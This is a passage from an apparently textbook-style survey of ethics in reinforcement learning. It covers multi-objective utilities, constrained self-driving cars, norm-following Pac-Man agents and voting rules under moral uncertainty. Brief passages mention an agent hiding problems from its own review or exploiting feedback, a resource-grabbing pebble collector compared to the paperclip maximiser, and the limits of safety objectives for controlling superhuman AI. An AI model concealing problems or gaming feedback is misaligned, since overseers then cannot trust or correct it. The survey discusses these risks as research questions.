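The table compares the two criteria under six rules. The last two come from research on fairness between people, which Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) review in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. The *Gini* rule sorts the returns and gives the lowest the largest weight, here 2/3, with 1/3 for the other. The *Nash* rule multiplies the returns and, with two values, takes the square root of the product.

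| Rule | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (4, 4) | Coin flip, utility of the average | Coin flip, average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| At least 3 on each (1 = pass) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Soft maximin | 2.40 | 3.22 | 3.58 | 2.40 |
| Gini | 3.33 | 4 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Nash | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

With equal weights, the last two columns agree. *AETDICE* (2026), which covers both criteria in one framework, explains that a linear rule gives the same answer whether we apply it before or after averaging. Under the other rules, the coin flip does well if we judge the average but badly if we judge each run.

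The utility of the average suits a policy that will run many times, when only the long-term balance matters, while the average utility suits cases where each run has to be acceptable by itself. If half of a hospital's patients recover in great discomfort and the other half are comfortable but don't recover, the averages may look fine even though no patient was treated well.

The coin flip also weakens the example as an argument against weighted sums. If only averages matter and the agent may choose at random, the compromise is unnecessary, because randomly choosing between two policies that can be found with weighted sums gives a better average on both values. The compromise is useful when the outcome of a single run matters, or when it is unacceptable to decide by chance how people are treated.

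*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds the option of applying the utility function to the reward at every step and summing the results. This makes sense for combinations that are dangerous at any moment, but it can be far too strict for values that people balance over time. For example, if the utility function is the minimum, an agent that earns (1, 0) and (0, 1) on alternate steps has a return of (4, 4) after eight steps, but its utility is 0 at every step and therefore 0 in total.

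The Nash rule also avoids the problem that made weights hard to interpret, because its ranking doesn't depend on the units we choose. If we measure one value in a unit twice as large, every option's score shrinks by the same factor. But the rule requires positive returns with a meaningful zero, so we couldn't use it to compare the two routes across town, whose returns are all negative.

### The cost: an agent that has to remember

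Standard algorithms rely on being able to add rewards step by step. Value iteration can store the best return from each state because the best way to continue doesn't depend on what the agent has already collected. With a non-linear rule for combining objectives, it can. For example, if the rule takes the minimum across objectives, (4, 0) and (0, 4) each score 0, but their sum, (4, 4), scores 4.

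*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example. In the first step, the agent receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and reaches the same state either way. It then chooses between the same two rewards. If it remembers the first reward, it can choose the other one and finish every run with (4, 4), so the smaller total is always 4. If its choice depends only on the current state, it picks the wrong reward in half the runs, and the smaller total averages 2.

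The usual solution is an *augmented state*, which adds the reward collected so far to the current state. The hospital robot's state was extended in a similar way to include a promise, but a running total can take many more values than a yes-or-no fact. Potential-based impact rewards avoid most of this added complexity because their total so far is the current potential minus the initial one, which the agent can read from the state.

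Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state needs rewards for as long as it acts, because it has to keep its running total up to date, whereas an ordinary agent no longer needs them once it has finished learning. Earlier researchers had overlooked this. Rewards are easy to provide in a video game, but robots often learn from rewards measured with thermal cameras or motion-capture sensors that their users won't have.

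The agent could instead estimate its rewards with a model that it learned during training. In the example, such a model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), so the agent wouldn't know which reward it had actually received. Suppose the agent also has a safe alternative that always ends with (3, 3). An agent with real rewards should take the gamble, since it can get a minimum of 4 every time, but with predicted rewards the gamble is worth only 2 on average, so the agent should take the safe option. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent on predicted rewards from the start if it won't have real ones later.

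Algorithms for the average utility have also improved. Vamplew and Foale cite a 2025 paper by Nianli Peng and colleagues that presents an algorithm with a provable approximation guarantee.

### Is one number enough?

Given the difficulties with non-linear rules, a designer might look for a single reward that does the same job. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that maximising one reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception, memory and planning. They regard problems with several objectives as special cases of maximising one reward, because a single reward can represent weighted combinations and even an aversion to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that weighted sums miss some compromises and that no single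 number can represent a lexicographic order. They regard a single reward as a special case of a vector reward, with only one component.

The best argument for a single number comes from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They start from preferences between gambles over possible histories and use four classic conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

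- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these conditions correspond to maximising the average of some utility. A designer can then reward each step by how much it changes the utility of the history so far. This covers every rule in the table above, as long as we judge each run separately. To make an agent choose (4, 4), we can reward it at the end of the run with the minimum of its two returns.

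Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step is enough if and only if a fifth condition also holds: putting the same step before two possible futures must scale the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. When this condition fails, adding memory to the state can help, as it does for agents with several objectives. The unreachable compromise is therefore an argument against weighted sums, but not against a single reward.

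Other preferences violate the conditions themselves. A lexicographic order violates continuity, and ranking options by the smallest component of their average violates independence. Under the second rule, (4, 4) beats (10, 0), but mixing each equally with (0, 10) gives averages of (2, 7) and (5, 5), which reverses the preference.

Such a reversal isn't obviously a mistake. Someone with one toy and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the toy to either child outright, even if they consider the two outcomes equally good. Independence forbids this preference. Completeness is also doubtful for human values, and Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared at all.

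Vamplew and colleagues give the practical case against a single reward as much weight as the mathematical one. Even if a suitable number exists, the people who write the reward are unlikely to know it. Engineers usually aren't ethicists, the people affected disagree, and priorities change. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can switch to a new trade-off almost immediately, while one that has learned only from the total reward has to learn again.

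Separate objectives can also help an agent recognise a situation it isn't prepared for. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. If the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, it can ask a person or shut down. A defender of the single reward could answer that an agent with one reward would also have a reason to ask if it were uncertain about what people want.

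The sharpest disagreement between the two papers is about safety. Silver and colleagues describe an agent that gets a reward for each round pebble it collects and might learn to build new technologies or found a corporation to collect more. They offer this as a sign of how much intelligence a simple reward could produce. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the thought experiment in which an AI uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Adding safety objectives would limit such an agent, but only to the extent that they measure the right things, and Vamplew and colleagues admit that their approach doesn't guarantee control over a superhuman AI.

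On the narrow question, Bowling and colleagues seem to me right that a single number can express a settled preference that meets their conditions.

 That leaves open how people arrive at a settled preference, and separate components help them to do so and to revise it later.

### Changing the trade-off after training

In their 2024 overview, Vamplew and colleagues describe agents that learn a set of policies in training and choose among them when they act. They cite an agent by Hadassah Harland and colleagues that watches a person's reaction after each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of what they prefer and switches to another policy. Learning a full set of policies may be impractical for very large models. Alexandre Rame and colleagues instead train one copy of a model for each objective and blend the copies' parameters in whatever proportion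 the user wants.

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, develop the idea of learning from reactions into a general framework, which they had not yet tested. The agent starts with a default policy, or with one that suited the same user before. It then treats facial expressions and tones of voice as feedback, so that users don't have to fill in ratings. One suggested formula for the change in the user's preference on objective *i* is

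Δᵢ = αᵢ ζ (observed rewardᵢ − ideal rewardᵢ) − τᵢ,

where ζ is the strength of the reaction, αᵢ is a scaling factor and τᵢ is a threshold for acting on it. As printed, a user who doesn't react at all still causes a change of −τᵢ. Presumably the threshold should cancel small changes instead of being subtracted from every one.

The agent can then switch to the policy that best fits the new preferences or move to the nearest one on the Pareto front. Moving to the nearest policy looks steadier to the user but takes longer to correct a large mismatch.

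The agent can correct itself only if it works out what a person is reacting to. A frown at a cleaning robot may mean that it is too noisy or that it missed a spot, which call for opposite corrections. Harland and colleagues also warn that an agent that reviews its own behaviour could hide problems or learn to exploit the feedback, so they suggest that it explain its changes.

The number of objectives is another limit. Most algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives, and most studies use two to four. An agent with one objective for each of Schwartz's basic values would need ten.

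The agent also receives this kind of feedback only after it has done something the user dislikes. Harland and colleagues accept that some of this is unavoidable, since nobody can know a new user's preferences perfectly, and they recommend combining their method with attempts to predict those preferences. Prediction matters most for irreversible side effects, such as a broken bottle, which the agent can't undo by switching policies.

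## A self-driving car bound by moral principles as constraints

A designer can rule out some behaviour in advance instead of correcting an agent after it has done something wrong. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) do this for a simulated self-driving car in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*. They object to putting ethics into the reward because small changes to a reward can cause large changes in behaviour, and because with a single reward the designer has to convert moral considerations into the same units as the task. In their system the reward covers only the task, and a moral principle determines which policies the car may choose from.

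### The best permitted policy

The system has three parts:

- The *task model* is an MDP with everything the car needs for the drive and nothing about morality.
- The *ethical context* holds the information needed to judge the car's behaviour, such as a list of forbidden states.
- The *moral principle* ρ is a function that takes a policy and returns true if it is moral and false if it isn't.

If V^π is the expected return of policy π, the car has to solve this problem:

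maximise V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π) being true.

Checking policies one by one would take far too long, so the solver works with *occupancy measures*. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with later times discounted. For example, if the car always reaches a crossroads after two steps, turns left there half the time and never comes back, then μ for turning left is 0.5γ². The expected return is the sum of μ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, where r(s, a) is the expected reward for that step.

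The counts also have to be consistent, because the car can only act in a state if it started there or arrived from another one. For every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a),

where d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to s′. Everything here is linear in μ, so linear programming can find the best counts. To get the policy, we divide each μ(s, a) by the total for its state, which gives the probability of each action there. If the moral principle is also linear in μ, the solver can treat it as one more constraint.

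### Three moral theories as constraints

*Divine command theory* holds that an action is right or wrong because a divine entity commands or forbids it. Svegliato and colleagues represent this with a set of forbidden states that the car must have no chance of entering. For every state *s*, action *a* and forbidden state *f*, the constraint is

T(s, a, f) × μ(s, a) = 0.

If an action has any chance of leading to a forbidden state, its count must be zero. The forbidden states are those where the car drives at high speed and, in a stricter setting, also those where it drives at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic.

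The theory of *prima facie duties* holds that people have several basic duties, which can conflict and none of which is absolute. Here the designer lists the duties, a penalty φ(δ, s′) for neglecting duty δ in state s′, and a tolerance τ. The expected total penalty must stay within the tolerance:

Σₛ Σₐ μ(s, a) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Σ_δ φ(δ, s′) ≤ τ,

where the last sum covers the duties neglected in s′. Researchers call an MDP with a limit on an expected total a *constrained MDP*. The car has a duty of smooth operation, which it neglects by driving slowly when there are few pedestrians, and a duty of careful operation, which it neglects by driving at high speed or at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. The penalty for careless driving is higher.

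This constraint doesn't quite match the paper's definition of the principle, because it discounts later penalties and the definition adds them up without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, neglecting a duty ten steps into the drive counts only about a third as much toward the tolerance as neglecting it at the start. The mismatch is small if the discount factor is close to 1 and the drive is short.

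In *virtue ethics*, the right action is the one a virtuous person would take in a similar situation. The designer supplies trajectories from a moral exemplar, and the car may take an action in a state only if the exemplar did so. The constraint is μ(s, a) ≤ 1 for these actions and μ(s, a) ≤ 0 for all others. The upper limit of 1 seems to be a mistake, because the count μ(s, a) can be much higher when the car stays in one place. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the car parks at its destination after 12 steps, the count for staying there is about 89, so the printed constraint would forbid the car to park permanently. A limit of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible count, would fix this.

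Even with that correction, the car copies only single steps, so it could join the first half of one exemplary drive to the second half of another. In a state that no exemplar visited, it may do nothing at all. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) instead treat virtue as a stable disposition that persists when incentives, partners or contexts change. They argue that duties written as constraints often work poorly in ambiguous or changing situations.

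Svegliato and colleagues describe their three encodings as simplified and encourage others to write more nuanced ones. Their follow-up, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, adds frameworks for problems that require a moral community, such as the group whose well-being a utilitarian would maximise.

### The price of morality

The simulated city has streets, county roads and highways with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. After turning onto a road, the car finds light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 or heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It then drives at the limit, 10 mph below it or 10 mph above it. The reward is the negative of the time taken.

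Svegliato and colleagues define the *price of morality* as the largest difference in expected return, over all states, between the best policy overall and the best moral policy. The table gives this price for three trips, as a percentage of the return of a car with no moral principle.

| Principle | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | No high speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
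| Forbidden states | Also no normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars | Cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Exemplars | Cautious and proactive | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The stricter set of forbidden states and the cautious exemplars add the same amount of travel time. The exemplars drive at normal speed in light traffic and slowly in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest way to drive without entering a forbidden state. The two theories differ on why an action is right, but they produce the same driving behaviour because the designer built the same driving rules into both.

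The last row is surprising because adding proactive exemplars raises the price of morality, nearly doubling it on the second trip. These exemplars avoid highways and the crowded areas around the school and the college. By the paper's definition, an action is permitted if *any* exemplar took it, so adding exemplars can only give the car more options and lower the price. Svegliato and colleagues presumably kept only the trajectories that were both cautious and proactive.

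### One duty and a shrinking tolerance

A small example shows what the tolerance does. Suppose a car's route goes past a school and then through an industrial estate, and the whole trip takes 300 seconds if the car never speeds. The car's one duty is to drive carefully. Speeding past the school saves 60 seconds and has a penalty of 3, while speeding through the estate saves 40 seconds and has a penalty of 1.

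Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the car speeds past the school and through the estate. Without discounting, the solver minimises 300 − 60*p* − 40*q* subject to 3*p* + *q* ≤ τ. Speeding saves 40 seconds per penalty point in the estate but only 20 at the school, so the solver allots the tolerance τ to speeding in the estate before allotting any to the school.

| Tolerance | Speeds past the school | Speeds through the estate | Average time | Best policy without randomising |
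|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Always | Always | 200 s | Speed on both roads (200 s) |
| 3 | 2/3 of trips | Always | 220 s | Speed past the school only (240 s) |
| 2 | 1/3 of trips | Always | 240 s | Speed through the estate only (260 s) |
| 1 | Never | Always | 260 s | The same (260 s) |
| 0.5 | Never | Half of trips | 280 s | Never speed (300 s) |
| 0 | Never | Never | 300 s | Never speed (300 s) |

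For several tolerances, the best policy is partly random. In the simulated city, too, the car with a tolerance of 9 chose randomly between normal and high speed on its first road. A designer who wants predictable behaviour has to solve a different problem, and the results can be odd. With a tolerance of 3, the best predictable car speeds past the school and drives carefully through the estate. Svegliato and colleagues obtain a predictable policy by taking the most probable action in each state, but here that means speeding on both roads, for a penalty of 4, which exceeds the tolerance.

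### What a constraint prevents

When violations are weighted, as in ethical embedding, the designer sets how much reward the agent loses per violation, and the number of violations depends on how much the agent gains from them. A constraint fixes how much violation is allowed, while the task reward the agent gives up to comply can vary. Suppose each second saved adds 1 to the car's reward and each penalty point subtracts 30. The weighted car then speeds through the estate, where it gains 40 and loses 30, but not past the school, where it would gain 60 and lose 90. A constraint with a tolerance of 1 produces the same behaviour. If the owner is in a hurry and makes every second count ten times as much, the weighted car speeds on both roads. The constrained car doesn't change its behaviour, because multiplying the task reward by ten affects neither which policies are permitted nor which of them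 is fastest.

However, the car will use the whole tolerance for almost any gain. If speeding through the estate saved only one second, a car with a tolerance of 1 would still do it.

Svegliato and colleagues also tested whether constraints are easier for developers to use. They recruited seven experts in planning and robotics who knew MDPs but not ethics, and gave them a model of the drive to an office from any starting point. Two violations, high speed in light traffic and normal speed in heavy traffic, were allowed at most once per drive on average. High speed in heavy traffic was never allowed. Each expert enforced these rules twice, in random order, once by changing the reward and once by defining duties, penalties and a tolerance.

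With duties, every expert produced a car that drove as fast as the rules allowed, with exactly one violation. With rewards, most of the cars either broke the rules or were slower than necessary. The average development time was 24 minutes with duties and 45 minutes with rewards.

Seven people is a small sample, and the task favoured the constraint. "At most once on average" is already a limit on an expected total, so the experts only had to copy it into the framework. To get the same result from a reward, they had to find a penalty that led to one violation from every starting point, though some drives offer more chances to save time by speeding than others. A rule such as "speed only if it saves more than a minute" would have been easier to express as a reward.

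Keeping ethics separate also lets a developer change the destination without rewriting the moral rules. But the rules are limited by the information they use. Svegliato and colleagues give the example of a car whose framework accounts for pedestrians but not wildlife, and recommend disclosing this in the owner's manual.

### No permitted policy, or too many

Sometimes no policy satisfies the principle. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system *unrealizable* and advise the developer to reconsider the system's moral implications, then perhaps change the model or the ethical context. This can easily happen with forbidden states, because even a tiny chance of entering one rules out an action. The simulated car can always stay where it is, so it has a permitted policy even when it has no permitted way to reach its destination. An agent that is already in trouble may not be able to stay put,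 and the constraint doesn't help it choose the least bad violation.

When some violations are allowed, someone has to decide how many. The tolerances of 3, 6 and 9 are meaningful only relative to the penalties, since doubling both leaves the same policies permitted. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use probabilities instead. For example, a rule might require a probability of at least 0.5 that the agent reaches its goal and avoids a pit. They acknowledge that such a threshold can seem arbitrary ("why not 0.51?") but point out that engineers often derive it from the failure rates of components and a wider argument about what is acceptable. This is reasonable for physical parts such as brakes, but a tolerance for rudeness has no obvious failure rate to be derived from. Their algorithm finds only a local optimum, so a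 better permitted policy may exist.

A single tolerance doesn't rank duties either. As with a planner's action costs, minor breaches can add up to as much as a serious one, and which duty the car neglects depends on what saves time. A separate limit for each duty would prevent this, and Svegliato and colleagues suggest combining several frameworks by requiring the car to satisfy all of them. But each added requirement makes it more likely that no policy will satisfy them all, and the designer still hasn't specified which requirement to relax in that case.

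### Limits on the average and limits on each run

The limit on neglected duties applies to the average over many trips. In the example with a tolerance of 3, the car speeds on both roads in two trips out of three, for a penalty of 4 each time, and only through the estate in the third, for a penalty of 1. The average penalty is exactly 3, but most trips exceed the limit.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, measured this effect in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and explores. In one test, killing a harmless creature counts as a violation. The agent can get food by killing these creatures, but it can also get food by farming.

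Craftax has too many states for a linear program. Singh and colleagues therefore enforce the average limit *d* with a standard method that subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each violation and adjusts λ during training:

λ ← λ + η(Ĉ − d),

where Ĉ is the recent average number of violations per game and η is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, while it is under. They compare this with a rule for single games, under which the agent's score counts almost fully as long as it has killed at most one creature, and hardly at all after that. This agent also observes its running totals, like the agents with augmented states.

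The table compares agents with similar average scores.

| Training method | Average score | Games with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one kill per game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| At most 0.5 kills on average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight on kills | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The difference between the first two rows is small, but it was much larger in a test that limited how much wood the agent could harvest. In that test, 10% of games had more than one violation under the per-game rule, compared with 55% under the average limit. This result is less certain because training failed in one of the three runs and the agents had little incentive to use their allowance. When Singh and colleagues instead pushed violations to nearly zero, every method, including the per-game rule, lost about 16% of the score.

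### Teaching norms to deep reinforcement learning agents

A designer may want to add a norm to an agent after training. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that obeys every traffic law but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Their method leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a planner based on answer set programming, a form of logic programming. At each step, the planner looks a few moves ahead and searches for a plan that avoids violations. If it can't find one, it minimises the total penalty for violations, and among equally good plans it prefers the actions the trained agent ranks highest.

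The agent can therefore still act when full compliance is impossible. In one test, a network router had to keep high-priority content in its cache for at least 20 time steps. Requests for such content filled the cache, and the router broke the norm 88 times with the planner and 95 times without it.

Planning further ahead reduces harm but takes more time. In a gridworld with a thousand plants, the trained agent trampled 11.2 of them per run on average. Planning one step ahead reduced this to 6.0, and planning six steps ahead with a wider view reduced it to 2.7, at about 0.4 seconds per decision. When half the living things were frogs that moved unpredictably, the same six-step planning took 6.5 seconds per decision.

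*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) builds these fixes into the policy of a deep reinforcement learning agent, which uses a neural network because there are too many states to list in a table. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) instead uses a method called *normative restraining bolts*. It writes the conditions for violating each norm in the temporal logic used by the hospital robot, turns each formula into an automaton, and subtracts a punishment from the reward whenever the automaton detects a violation.

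Both teams used the video game Pac-Man, in which the player earns extra points for eating ghosts that are temporarily scared. A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat any ghosts, and a "vegetarian" one may eat only blue ghosts. In the table, DQN and PPO are standard algorithms for training a network.

| Method | Vegan: violations per game | Vegan: games won | Vegetarian: violations per game | Vegetarian: games won |
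|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner added to a trained agent | 0.19 | 88% | 0.05 | 74% |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 89% | 0.03 | 88% |
| Restraining bolt, DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 0.053 | 90% |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 0.024 | 88% |

Without norms, an agent ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. The bolts did best on the vegan norm, but OFTEN-DEEPRL beat one of the two bolts on the vegetarian norm. Neufeld and colleagues took the figures for the first two rows from the earlier paper and gave their own agents more training. The planning methods need an abstract model of the game and handle only norms that apply at every moment, such as "never eat a ghost". The bolts need no such model, but someone has to choose the punishments, which Neufeld and colleagues did by running 100 search trials per set of norms.

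They also tested a norm that applies only after the agent has broken another one, which philosophers call a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. If Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must then give up a turn. This norm would never apply under a constraint that excludes every policy that ever eats a ghost. With punishments, the PPO agent ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and almost always gave up a turn afterwards.

In that test and one other, a "hungry" norm conflicted with the vegan one by requiring Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. Neufeld and colleagues gave the hungry norm priority. With only these two norms, the PPO agent behaved as intended, eating about one ghost per game and winning 82% of games. With the same punishments, the DQN agent won 18%. It broke the hungry norm in 41% of games and ate only 0.09 ghosts per game. So in about half of its games it broke neither norm, which is possible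 only if it never reached 100 points, presumably because it stalled or let a ghost catch it. A strict constraint against breaking either norm would not have helped, because it permits only policies that never reach 100 points. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) proposes a preliminary definition of *norm avoidance* and a partial solution to it for reinforcement learning.

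## A trolley simulation: acting when moral theories disagree

Svegliato and colleagues' self-driving car follows whichever moral theory its designer chose. But a designer may not know which theory is right, which philosophers call *moral uncertainty*. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents that take several theories into account at once, which nobody had implemented before.

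The simulation puts the trolley problem on a small grid, with one bystander on the side track and between 1 and 10 people on the main track, a number that varies at random between runs. The agent has to reach a switch in time to divert the trolley. Under utilitarianism, everyone who is harmed counts, while under this simple version of deontology, only harm that the agent causes counts.

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
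|---|---|---|
| Flip the switch | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

### Why the theories need a common scale

Each theory *i* has a *credence* Cᵢ, which is how strongly the agent or its designer believes it, and the credences add up to 1. Each theory also has a *choiceworthiness* function Wᵢ(s, a, s′), which scores how good a step is according to the theory. The result resembles a MOMDP with one objective per theory, except that an agent with several values cares about all of them, whereas perhaps only one of the theories is correct.

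The obvious rule is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. The agent learns from a single reward, the average of the theories' scores weighted by credence:

R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(s, a, s′).

If *c* is the agent's credence in utilitarianism, flipping the switch scores −*c* − (1 − *c*) = −1 and doing nothing scores −*c*X. The agent flips the switch when *c* is above 1/X, so with five people on the track (X = 5), it needs a credence above 20%.

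Ecoffet and Lehman then multiplied deontology's scores by ten. Deontology still prefers doing nothing to flipping the switch, but flipping it now scores −*c* − 10(1 − *c*). With five people at risk, the agent flips the switch only if *c* exceeds 10/14, or about 71%. If a designer gives each theory 50%, the agent flips the switch under the original scores and does nothing under the multiplied ones, even though both sets of scores represent the same theories.

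The driver's weights had a similar problem with units, but we could solve that by asking how many minutes the driver would give up to save a litre of fuel. It is much less clear how many injured people equal one unit of deontological wrong. The lack of a common unit also gives extreme theories too much influence. Suppose a theory with 1% credence scores flipping the switch at −1,000. That contributes −10 to the average, which outweighs the four people saved even if utilitarianism has the other 99%. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) calls an outcome fanatical when a theory with little support has an outsized effect like this.

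Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that researchers could infer a common scale from experts' judgments about cases. They would use expected choiceworthiness to combine theories that are already comparable into one theory. For the other theories they turn to voting, following philosophical work that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) develop at length in *Moral Uncertainty*. The aim is *proportional say*, meaning that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it uses.

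### Nash voting: spending a budget

In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory and casts its votes. All these voters start a run with the same budget *B*. At each step *t*:

1. Voter *i* gives every action *a* a vote vᵢ(a), which is negative if the vote is against it.
2. The agent takes the action with the highest total Σᵢ Cᵢ vᵢ(a).
3. Each voter pays for its votes, at a cost of Σₐ |vᵢ(a)|.

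A voter's costs over the whole run can't exceed *B*. If it tries to spend more than it has left, the algorithm scales its votes down to fit, and it has no votes for the rest of the run. The voters train against one another, each trying to get the highest total choiceworthiness for its own theory. The intended result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no voter gains by switching strategy alone. (The Nash rule for combining returns is a different method.)

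Multiplying a theory's scores by ten makes no difference here, because the budget stays the same. However, in a run with only one trolley problem, neither voter gains by keeping votes for later, so each puts its whole budget on its preferred option and the theory with the higher credence wins. The agent needs a credence of 50% in utilitarianism to flip the switch, whether that would save one extra person or nine. Ecoffet and Lehman call this defect *stakes insensitivity*.

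A second grid adds a large man whom the agent can push in front of the trolley, and puts two people on the side track.

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Flip the switch | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

If ten people are on the main track, flipping the switch looks like a good compromise because it is nearly the best option for both utilitarianism and deontology. But Nash voting almost never chose it, because the voter with the higher credence can always get its first choice. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the voters without information about which theory the opposing voter represented, the agent sometimes flipped the switch. This suggests that the failure to compromise comes partly from the voters' ability to predict their opponent perfectly.

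### Variance voting: rescaling preferences

*Variance voting* prevents tactical votes by computing each theory's votes from its preferences. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total choiceworthiness that theory *i* can expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its actual policy. With *k* actions, the algorithm first finds the average score in each state and the typical spread around it:

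μᵢ(s) = (1/k) Σₐ Qᵢ(s, a)

σᵢ² = Eₛ[(1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²],

where Eₛ is the average over the states the agent encounters. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ.

Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies their spread by ten, so the two changes cancel when the scores are divided by the spread. The original formula includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero when a theory gives every option the same score.

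The rule is closely related to Nash voting. Suppose a theory's votes must be a rescaled version of its preferences, and each vote uses up budget equal to its square. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that, if the sequence of states is fixed, a theory gets the most influence from its budget by subtracting the average from its preferences and dividing the result by their spread.

Variance voting responds to stakes only because it averages the spread over many states. If it rescaled each choice separately, any choice between two options would become +1 against −1, and the theory with the higher credence would always win. Because the spread covers both runs with few people on the track and runs with many, utilitarianism gets a strong vote when ten people are in danger and a weak one when there are two. Variance voting also chooses the compromise on the second grid, flipping the switch when the credences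 are fairly close. The range of credences over which it does this widens as X rises.

### An option that nobody wants

The weakness of variance voting appears on a grid where the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" event, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. An agent following either theory alone would never trigger it, yet adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously flipped the switch.

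This happens because the −300 greatly increases utilitarianism's spread. Dividing by this larger spread shrinks its vote on everything else, while deontology's vote shrinks much less. The table shows the size of the effect if we reduce each grid to a single choice and let X vary evenly from 1 to 10. The agent flips the switch when its credence in utilitarianism is above the value in the table.

| People on the track | Expected choiceworthiness | Same, deontology × 10 | Nash voting | Variance voting | Variance voting with doomsday |
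|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% | 50% | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% | 50% | 37% | 78% |

The doomsday option had no effect on Nash voting, because voters don't need to spend anything on an option that can't win. The designer could delete any option that every theory rejects, but would have to restore doomsday if a third theory with a tiny credence favoured it.

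Some defect of this kind is unavoidable, because Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule without randomness can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter is a dictator. Variance voting respects unanimity. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options but can violate unanimity, though they haven't proved it.

An agent can get around Arrow's theorem by picking a theory at random at every step, with probabilities equal to its credences, and following it. However, if a theory with 0.1% credence recommends permanently shutting down the internet, the agent has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand steps.

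Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use chance in a more promising way. They imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. Their preferred version is based on *proportional chances voting*, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the delegates can bargain before voting, the risk of losing gives them a reason to compromise. In the second trolley grid, with five people on the main track and equal credences, a vote without a deal gives an even chance of pushing the man or doing nothing. The average score is −3 for utilitarianism and −2 for deontology. Flipping the switch scores −2 and −1, so both sides prefer it. The same holds for any credence between 25% and 75%, and nobody has to compare the two theories' scales.

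### Saving votes and being outvoted later

Philosophers usually discuss moral uncertainty as a single choice among possible worlds, but an agent that acts over time makes many small choices, and this changes both voting rules.

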